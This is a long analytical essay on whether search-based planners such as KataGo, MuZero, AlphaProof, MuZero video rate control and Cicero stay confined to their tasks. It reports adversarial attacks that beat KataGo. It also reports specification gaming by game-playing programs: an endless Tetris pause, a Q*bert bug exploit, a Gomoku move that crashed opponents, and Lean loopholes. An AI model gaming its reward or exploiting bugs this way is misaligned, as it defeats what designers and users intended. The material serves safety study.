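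Rischel is right about AlphaGo Zero as DeepMind built it, but his two reasons are not equally useful for other systems. A designer could keep the reward inside a single task and still give the planner a model of the people and machines around it. Then only the first reason would support his conclusion, and Go doesn't test whether that reason is enough on its own.

### How KataGo lost to a weak player

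Rischel's argument doesn't require the learned value to be accurate. This is fortunate, because the value in at least one program of this kind has a serious flaw. KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu, first published in 2019, with AlphaZero's basic design and a more efficient training process. Professionals use it to analyze their games. It plays at a superhuman level with a little over a hundred visits per move. (A visit is roughly one simulation.)

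In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not look inside it. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's training resembled AlphaZero's, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's policy to predict the reply. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo that did no searching. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later gave KataGo a larger search budget, up to 131,072 visits per move.

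The first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends games. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, territory with enemy stones still in it may not count. The adversary left scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if it had won. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. After its last move, when it was one move from losing by about 86 points, its value function typically put its chance of winning above 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points.

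The researchers blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while useful moves remained, and the first adversary then lost every game. But the patch created a new weakness, because passing is the only good move in some positions. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it exposed a much more fundamental flaw.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group of its own and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would easily notice the danger and rescue the ring. KataGo's value function usually gives KataGo a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

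| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing patch | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing patch | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, without the patch | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary itself loses to amateurs, and a public Go server ranked it at about the level of a novice. But the weakness it found is more general than its particular moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free moves at the start. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

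### Why more search didn't fix it

In principle, an unlimited search would make the value function irrelevant, as it would for Stockfish. In practice, more search did help KataGo. The researchers took ten positions where KataGo still had a winning move, all from games it went on to lose. It had chosen wrongly in all ten with 1,600 visits, but chose correctly in eight with 500,000.

But the adversary trained against larger searches set deeper traps. In its wins, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with about six for an earlier adversary. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions it had lost with a million. It still chose a losing move in all five.

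The selection rule helps explain why such a large search can still miss the saving move. Say the policy gives that move a probability of 0.001, and its score starts 0.5 below the favorite's. If c is 1.5 and we ignore the favorite's own small bonus, the search needs about 111,000 visits before the saving move's bonus closes the gap and the search tries that move once. The search then has to find the right continuation, several moves deep, using the same policy and value function.

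Averaging over thousands of positions during the search doesn't solve the problem either, because KataGo's value function overrates the ring in almost every position where the ring is still on the board.

### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a version from May 2023. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 17.5% when KataGo searched with 100,000.

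Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, which might make it poor at recognizing large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move.

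They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Almost all of these adversaries won with some form of the ring. The exception is the 91% result, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids.

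The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and winning at 65,536 took another adversary with much more training. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little compute, but the protection didn't carry over to variations that a human would treat as the same trick. They conclude that the convolutional network isn't the cause of the weakness, and they suspect self-play or deep learning in general.

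Self-play is a plausible cause because the value measures how well a position does against a copy of the same program, which has the same blind spot. If neither copy can attack a ring, building one carries no penalty, and the value function learns that rings are safe, as they are against that opponent. Training against a varied population of opponents might find such weaknesses earlier, but Tseng and colleagues only propose this.

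### Is a wrong value still benign?

When KataGo erred, it passed too early, lost a ring of stones or gave away two stones, and the worst consequence was a lost game. Even when its value function was wrong by almost the full width of its scale, the only result was a Go move. So the engines' safety record can't depend on the accuracy of their values.

The word "benign" can cover two different claims. Jebari and Lundborg argue that AlphaZero's value only scores arrangements of pieces, so it gives the program no reason to pursue anything else. KataGo is consistent with that. The other claim is that learning from millions of games produces a value that a planner can safely maximize. KataGo is strong evidence against this, because its value function gives some of its highest scores to positions that KataGo is about to lose.

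The two-move game had the same fault on a small scale, when the program went left because its value was learned from careless opponents. A search favors positions with high scores, and it can't distinguish a good position from an overrated one unless it goes far enough ahead. With KataGo, an opponent had to steer the game toward the overrated positions. A planner with many more options might reach overrated positions without an opponent, by choosing whatever scores best.

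The result also complicates the idea that a tight search budget is a safety measure. KataGo made mistakes less often as its budget grew. A smaller budget only leads to more lost games in a closed domain such as Go, but in a system that acts on the world, a limit that prevents the search from finding an elaborate harmful plan could also prevent it from detecting that an ordinary-looking plan ends badly.

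KataGo's flaw is relevant beyond Go because Go should have been an easy case. The rules are exact, the possible moves are few, and the program had trained against an opponent that was always trying to win. The attack took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Players and researchers had used KataGo for about three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, anyone exploiting the flaw. A general system's value would have to cover situations that are much harder to define and practice. A long record of good decisions would be weak evidence that its value had no similar gap, and a mistake there would do more harm than losing a game of Go.

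## MuZero: planning in a model learned from play

AlphaZero's designers wrote the rules of each game into its search, so the search could represent only what those rules described. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches in much the same way but learns its model of the game from its own play. If engines are safe because their designers fixed what the search can represent, MuZero should be a harder case, since nobody fixed what its model contains.

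### Three functions instead of a rulebook

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the model from three neural networks. The *representation function* converts recent observations into a *hidden state*, a block of numbers. In Atari games it receives the last 32 screens and the joystick actions that led to them. In chess it receives the last 100 positions, rather than the eight AlphaZero received, because a draw can depend on much earlier moves.

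The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any reward, such as points scored. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once, to the real board, and then the dynamics function three times. Its Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of hidden states and receives no new observation until MuZero has moved.

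Training uses recorded games. Take a moment in a game of Ms. Pac-Man and the five actions that followed it. The representation function encodes the screens up to that moment. The dynamics function then applies the five recorded actions one after another, without access to any later screen. Training compares the predictions with the record at the starting moment and after each step, and adjusts the networks to reduce this quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

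loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for steps 0 to 5

The predicted reward should match the points the program scored at that step, though board games have no reward term. As in AlphaZero, the policy should match the search's visits and, in board games, the value should match the final result. In Atari games, the value should match the points from the next ten actions plus the search's estimate of everything after them. Training adjusts all three functions together, so an error at the fifth step can change how the representation function encodes the first screen.

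In Atari games, MuZero multiplies the value of future points by 0.997 for each action before they arrive. It picks 15 actions a second, so points 15 seconds away count for about half as much as immediate ones, and points a minute away for about 7%. This makes the Atari version fairly short-sighted even within a single game.

The loss never compares a hidden state with the real board or screen, so the model can drop any detail that doesn't help it predict reward, value or policy. In the two-move game from the start, both replies to right end in a draw, so MuZero could give those two final positions the same hidden state and plan just as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, compare this to knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry without modeling the pattern of the raindrops.

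### Illegal moves and finished games

MuZero uses its dynamics function instead of the rules to predict what follows from each move. AlphaZero also used the rules to determine which moves were legal and when a game was over, and MuZero's search has very little help with either.

At the real position, the game supplies a list of legal moves, and the search considers only those. Deeper in the tree there is no such list, and the search could try to move a piece that the opponent captured two moves earlier. But illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so the policy quickly learns to give them almost no probability, and the search seldom visits them.

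The search also has no signal that a game has ended, so it can continue past checkmate. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as continuing forever with the same result, whatever moves follow. The network should then predict the same value for every position after the end.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row, one search continued after Black had won and let White complete five in a row too. The predicted result did not change. Values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. The decoded boards were blurry for these impossible positions and for positions where a stone had been placed on an occupied point.

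MuZero worked "without the rules" only in a limited sense, because its designers still gave it the layout of the board, a fixed list of conceivable moves, the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game.

### Where more search stops helping

In both training and testing, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, which have at most 18 actions. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go with a smaller network. Across 57 Atari games, its median margin over random play was about 20 times that of human testers. It beat R2D2, the previous best program, in 42 of the 57. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753.

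A search of 800 simulations takes about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to 10 seconds per move, and it kept getting stronger with more time, gaining about as much as AlphaZero did with perfect rules. They later extended the test to 50 seconds and reported a total gain of more than 1,000 Elo.

In Atari games, by contrast, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then leveled off and eventually fell a little. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the action its policy ranks highest. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari games than in Go.

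An inaccurate model limits what more search can achieve. With unlimited time, Stockfish would play perfect chess because it searches using the exact rules, whereas MuZero would play perfectly in the game its learned model describes, which may differ from the real one.

### How the model does away from familiar play

Two later studies measured that difference. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 small MuZero agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were almost exact for short series. They got worse for longer ones, even when the agent played in its usual way, and were worse still for actions it rarely chose. In the two control tasks, a model from early in training also badly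 misjudged the better play that the same agent learned later.

He and colleagues then ran the search in the model without the policy or the value function. They gave every action the same probability and scored positions by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. When they restored the policy, search did better than the policy alone in both control tasks, but not in Breakout. Their explanation is that the policy, besides saving time, favors actions that resemble past play, and those are the actions the model predicts best.

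Guei and colleagues found a similar pattern with their decoder. Decoded Go boards were still clear after a few imagined moves and blurry after twenty. Small moving objects on Atari screens, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, blurred sooner. The decoder was also less accurate on positions from the beginning of training, which the final program no longer reached.

Yet the programs played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute partly to errors averaging out. In Go, the estimated value was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly canceled out over a line of moves, unlike KataGo's errors about rings of stones. In Pong, the errors were all in the same direction but stayed small enough to do no harm. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores dropped once the search reached thousands of simulations.

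Both studies used much smaller systems than DeepMind's, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger ones. The general pattern probably does, since DeepMind's own Atari scores also stopped improving with more search.

MuZero's policy acts somewhat like an informal safety boundary, because it keeps most of the search close to what the program has done before. A plan unlike anything in training will get few visits, but the policy does not rule it out. MuZero selects actions by nearly the same rule as AlphaZero, so a large enough search will still reach actions on which the model has had little training. If the model predicts too high a value for one of them, the program may choose it. A small search budget gives some protection against this, although in an Atari game only the score is at stake.

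### Does a learned model open the boundary?

MuZero's hidden states could in principle represent anything that helps predict reward, value and policy, including the engineers who run it. In training, though, every observation is a board or a screen, every action is a move or a joystick position, and every reward is a game result or a number of points, so tracking the engineers would not improve any of the predictions. In board games, MuZero also sends a game to training only after it finishes, so if someone switched off the machine halfway through, MuZero would learn nothing from the interrupted game.

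The boundary is therefore set by the data instead of the rulebook, which makes it harder to inspect. Nobody can read a hidden state the way they can read Stockfish's code, and a decoder shows only the kind of thing it was trained to produce.

The boundary is also easier to move. The algorithm is not specific to games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped it would be useful in robotics and industrial control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with influencing later work on chance events, complex sets of actions and learning from stored data. If designers trained the same three functions on data from a factory, the model would cover whatever in the factory affected the reward.

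Even in Atari, the data come from the program that runs the game, including its bugs, and not only from the game itself. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an emulator (software that imitates the old console) that sent a reward of minus one million whenever the score in Asterix reached a million. A model trained on this emulator would learn the penalty as a rule of the game. MuZero's average score in Asterix was 998,425, which would be consistent with stopping just short of the penalty, but Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report whether their emulator had the bug.

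### Players that exploited the software

If a learned model can pick up a game's bugs, a search using that model could plan to exploit them. Three other game-playing programs found flaws or loopholes in the software they interacted with. None was close to MuZero in general strength, and only one planned ahead.

| Player | Look-ahead search | What it represented | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert network, 2018 | None | The last few screens | Set off a bug worth nearly a million points |
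| Tetris program, 2013 | Up to about 13 seconds ahead | The game console's memory | Paused just before losing and never resumed |
| Five-in-a-row network, 1997 | None | The board | Placed a stone so far away that opposing programs crashed |

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved networks to play it. They made random changes to a network's weights, had about 800 variants play, combined the 50 best and repeated the process for hours. One network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The next level never started, but the platforms blinked and the network quickly gained many points. This happened in only 8 of 30 test games.

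Another network kept jumping off the edge to lure an enemy after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the network lost a life with each jump but earned it back with the points for the kill. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, says instead that the game failed to count the lost life. The networks reacted to the screen without predicting anything, and evolution kept whatever scored well. Everything they exploited was inside the game program. MuZero averaged 72,276 points at Q\*bert, far below R2D2's 408,850, so it probably did not rely on the million-point bug.

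The Tetris player resembles AlphaZero more closely, because it combines search with a learned measure of success. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, wrote a program that plays Nintendo games after analyzing a short recording of a person playing. It finds values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tend to go up, and treats increases in them as progress. It tests 40 short button sequences, each followed by 40 possible continuations, in the emulator itself. It then plays the best sixth of a second of input and repeats the search.

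The program was terrible at Tetris. Murphy suspects that it stacked pieces carelessly because each placed piece immediately earned a few points. When the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused. It could use the pause button only because the person in the recording had needed it to get through the menus. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks a paused game looked like modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

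The endless pause was specification gaming, much like sitting still forever in the two-move game. The program was avoiding "game over", a state of the console's memory that its search could reach and score. It was not avoiding its own shutdown, because the power supply of Murphy's computer was not part of that memory. The pause is good evidence that a learned value with a bounded search can produce something its designer did not want, but it is no evidence that such a planner will act outside its game.

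### The move that crashed other computers

The five-in-a-row player is harder to dismiss. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* traces it to a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, which ended with a tournament on an infinitely large board. Most students entered ordinary search programs. One entry was an evolved network that took the board as input and gave the coordinates of its move in a format that allowed enormous numbers. It evolved to make a very distant move right away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, and a crash counted as a forfeit.

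This is an anecdote about a class project, but it counts against the broadest version of the claim that game players stay within their games. The network won these games through an effect on another program's memory, though it had no representation of that program and did no planning. Because a crash counted as a win, networks that played far away won more often, and evolution selected for them.

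A closed representation is therefore not enough to keep a player's effects inside the game. The result must also be independent of everything outside the game. AlphaZero met this condition in training, because the coded rules alone decided who had won and it could only make moves on the board. Whether a system meets the condition depends on how its designers run the games and record the results, which nobody could learn by studying the network.

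If MuZero had trained in the Texas tournament, with distant moves among its options and crashes recorded as wins, its model would have learned that a distant move leads to a hidden state with a value close to that of a certain win. That hidden state would need no information about memory or computers, because the loss only trains the model to predict reward, value and policy. The search would then find the distant move, and MuZero would play it. This would be a borderline case of world-directed planning, since the search would choose the move for the win and the win would come from the crash. A decoder trained on boards would show only a stone far from the others.

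## AlphaProof and video compression: the design outside games

Designers lose nothing by confining a chess program to chess, because nobody needs it to do anything else. Proofs and smaller video files are useful in their own right, so they better test whether a planner of this kind can do valuable work without leaving its task. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, has applied such planners to both.

### Proving a theorem move by move

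AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the details in *Nature* as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

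A Lean proof starts with a goal, the statement to prove, and changes it with commands called *tactics*. Suppose the goal is to show that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The induction tactic replaces this with two smaller goals: the formula works for *n* = 0, and if it works for one number, it works for the next. An algebra tactic can then prove each one. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply and accepts the proof when no goals remain.

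In AlphaProof, the remaining goals are like a chess position, tactics are like moves, and an empty list of goals is like checkmate. Lean serves as the rules, determining which tactics are legal, what goals each one leaves and whether the proof is complete. As in AlphaZero's self-play, nothing outside the domain affects the result.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's does. The policy proposes six tactics for a goal, and the search can get more if it keeps returning to that goal. When a tactic splits a goal, every part must be proved. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on the design, the search therefore passes back the score of the hardest part. If the two halves of the induction scored 0.9 and 0.2, the split would be worth 0.2. Minimax scores an opponent's turn the same way, by assuming the opponent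 will pick the option worst for the player, which here is the part AlphaProof is least likely to prove.

AlphaZero picks from a fixed list of moves. For chess, the MIRI staff member proposed checking all the moves in advance, but nobody could do this for AlphaProof, because its moves are tactics, pieces of text that can include any formula. Lean limits what AlphaProof can do, because it responds to a tactic only by changing the list of goals or returning an error.

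The checker also makes mistakes in the value function much less harmful. KataGo lost the game when it overrated a position, whereas AlphaProof only wastes some of its search when it overrates a goal. That mistake can't produce a false theorem because only a finished proof counts and Lean checks all of it, but most useful work has no checker like this.

### Practice problems and the 2024 Olympiad

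Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on 300 billion tokens, then trained it on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The network may well have learned things from that much text that AlphaZero could not have learned from chess positions. If so, AlphaProof is a mild example of a planner that knows something about the world but can act only inside its domain.

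AlphaProof then needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove the statement it was given. Every proof that Lean accepted became training data for the network.

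AlphaProof's search budget for a problem started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% after each failure, reaching the cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. AlphaProof also used a formula to choose which problems to practice. Problems classed as "interesting" got full weight, undecided ones got a tenth of that, and fully proved ones got a thousandth. These choices could only change which theorems AlphaProof worked on and for how long.

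For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test by practicing on variations of each problem until it could solve the original. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. A TPU-day is one TPU, a Google AI chip, running for a day.

| Computing per problem | Learned during the test | Algebra solved | Number theory solved | Combinatorics solved |
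|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row has 360,000 times the computing power of the first, and the system found more proofs. As with Stockfish, this suggests that the budget wasn't what kept the system inside its task. It also stayed inside its task when it continued learning during the test, since Lean still determined the reward.

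At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems took up to three days on a problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

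### Errors that Lean can't catch

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. For example, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean by convention. In ordinary mathematics, no number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, but if someone asks for one, a prover can answer *x* = 0 and Lean will accept it. This would be specification gaming, and a good search would find it immediately.

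One of AlphaProof's published proofs, for a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, legitimately uses a similar convention. In Lean, an infinite sum that doesn't converge has the value 0, so the proof concludes that a series must converge because its sum is positive.

Mistranslated problems did little harm in training, because each was still a definite statement to prove or disprove, but they matter when someone wants to use the answer.

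A bug in the checker would be worse. If Lean accepted a single contradiction, a prover could derive any statement from it, and training would reward the prover for using it everywhere. AlphaProof would then be exploiting a bug for reward, as some Atari programs did to score points. Its theorems would be worthless, though theorems would still be its only output.

Restricting a prover to Lean is a weaker safeguard than restricting a chess engine to legal moves. Lean is a full programming language, and some of its commands can run other programs or change files on the computer. The prover's designers therefore need to block those commands or isolate the machine. Training would be unlikely to teach the prover to use such commands unless they helped it get a proof past the checker.

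### One number per video frame

Video compression has no exact checker, and ordinary viewers watch the results. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applied MuZero to libvpx, an open-source program that streaming services widely use to compress video into the VP9 format.

libvpx encodes each frame using a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to store the picture. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more data. The user sets a target for the average data rate, so data used on a quiet opening isn't available for a busy ending. Choosing these numbers is called *rate control*, and it was the only part of libvpx that MuZero took over.

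Mandhane and colleagues trained their system, MuZero-RC, on 20,000 clips of three to seven seconds, and each episode was the encoding of one clip. The system received statistics about the whole clip and the results for the frames it had already encoded. At the end of the clip, it earned +1 if it beat its own average record for the same clip and target, and −1 if it did not. If both the new attempt and the record met the target, the one with the better picture won. Otherwise, the one that overshot the target by less won.

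Mandhane and colleagues tested MuZero-RC on 3,062 five-second clips from YouTube videos. At equal picture quality, it used 4.72% less data on average than libvpx's own rate control, and a variant that was also rewarded for using less data used 6.28% less. MuZero-RC exceeded the target rate on 20% of the videos, compared with 64% for libvpx. In one clip, MuZero-RC held back data during the first 140 frames for a scene change near the end, while libvpx ran short and encoded the last frames badly.

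These savings are based on a simple quality measure that compares the video's pixels with the original's. On VMAF, which measures perceived quality, MuZero-RC saved only 0.53% and the variant saved 1.88%. The gains from training on the pixel measure carried over only partly to what viewers notice. This is a familiar weakness of learned values, but here it only made the saving smaller.

The system also ran no search in these tests. During training, it ran 200 simulations for each choice, and the policy learned to imitate the search. Encoding has to be quick, so in the tests Mandhane and colleagues used the setting the policy gave the highest probability. The policy still saved data for a scene more than a hundred frames away. Little or no search during use therefore doesn't show that a system's behavior is short-sighted.

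The reward scheme shows how ending an episode after each clip can make a system safer. Suppose MuZero-RC's running average quality score for a clip is 40, and each new attempt counts for a tenth of the average. One deliberately bad attempt at 30 would earn −1 and lower the average to 39. Every later attempt at 40 would then earn +1, because the average would rise toward 40 without reaching it. A system that added up its rewards over many clips would gain by doing bad work first. MuZero-RC has no such incentive because its training counts only the reward for the current clip, and a bad attempt loses that reward.

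MuZero-RC changes real video files, which affects the pictures people see and the data they pay for. But it can only choose among 256 settings, and the encoder computes its reward without any information from viewers. If a streaming company instead rewarded it for the number of minutes people watched, training would favor settings for their effect on viewers. The system would then be world-directed in a small way, even though its available actions were the same. The narrow set of actions would limit how much it could do, but wouldn't prevent it from aiming at effects outside the encoder.

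### Proofs from general-purpose models

AlphaProof's lead in mathematics didn't last. At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI system scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reports that the OpenAI system worked within the students' time limits, without the internet or mathematical software, and that a Google DeepMind system got the same score.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model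 to write them up, and the model translated each one into Lean afterward.

The largest release came on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model had attempted. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even finding an approximate answer slightly better than standard methods provide is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an "internal frontier model" and puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

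The model in OpenAI's October announcement is very probably a general model and not a prover like AlphaProof, because OpenAI says that it tests its internal models on mathematics "and other sciences" and is working to release this one. The announcement does not call the model general-purpose.

The announcement also doesn't say whether the model used Lean during its search. According to Leech and colleagues, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If the model had searched until Lean accepted an answer, as AlphaProof does, every result would have had one. So the model can't have used Lean to check most of its final answers, although it may have used Lean to test individual steps. The Unique Games proof does have a Lean version, but OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the model used that version in its search or whether it was written afterward.

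The order of discovery and checking is clearer for the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how long waves can stay sharply focused. The model's proof works in every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 杨 (2026) says that OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and completed the Lean version the next day. Here, as in August, Lean checked a proof that the model had already found.

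The translation into Lean leaves the same gap as before. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The gap is sometimes small. The formal statement of a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition. The formal proof can also cover less than the papers claim. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean checked one counterexample, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

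### Can closed provers still compete?

Keeping Lean inside the search still has advantages. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) described an agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between a language model's suggestions and Lean's checks, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones, so a better-designed search around Lean was still useful.

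OpenAI's October results probably cost a similar amount. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. The two groups of problems are too different to compare success rates fairly, but the October results include solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-ranked list of the most important in mathematics. A mathematician who wants a hard theorem proved now has good reason to start with a general model and use Lean afterward.

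This weakens the precedent more than any failure of AlphaProof would have. Mathematics suits a closed planner unusually well, because its rules are exact, proofs can be checked quickly and reliably, and people care about its problems. If general models perform better even there, developers will have little commercial reason to keep a planner closed in fields without a checker. Compression is a partial exception, because a small specialized network that picks one number per frame runs faster than a large general model.

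Lean also protects against less when it is used only after the search. In AlphaProof, Lean limits what the planner can do at every step, whereas in OpenAI's August results it only checked finished arguments, which the model could have produced in any way its tools allowed. People also get much more from the model than a proof that Lean can check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, so she asked Astra to explain parts of it. The Lean proof lets her trust the theorem without trusting the model, but it doesn't establish that the model's explanations are correct or show what else the model did during its three hours of work.

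## Cicero and web agents: search whose actions reach people and websites

Unlike AlphaProof, Meta's program Cicero dealt directly with people. It used a learned value and a short search to plan its moves in the board game Diplomacy, and it also wrote messages to the other players. Web agents are language models that operate a browser, clicking and typing on websites. Planning is bounded in both cases, but the actions reach people and websites rather than only a board or a proof checker.

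### How Cicero chose its moves

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before World War I and compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise anything because no agreement is binding. Then all players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so much of the talk is about who will help whom.

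Self-play alone works badly in the full game of Diplomacy. Meta's researchers had already built a program that was superhuman in a two-player version, but the same method did poorly against several humans because it had learned habits that human allies didn't expect. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues tied Cicero's planning to an *anchor policy*, which imitates human players by predicting what a person would do, given the board and the conversation so far.

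Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player looks for a policy that does well on this formula:

expected value − λ · (distance from the anchor policy)

The expected value comes from a value function that Cicero learned through self-play. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets how much human habits count. The best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to

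anchor probability · exp(value / λ)

The algorithm works this out for every player, updates the values to reflect what the others now seem likely to do, and averages the results over many rounds.

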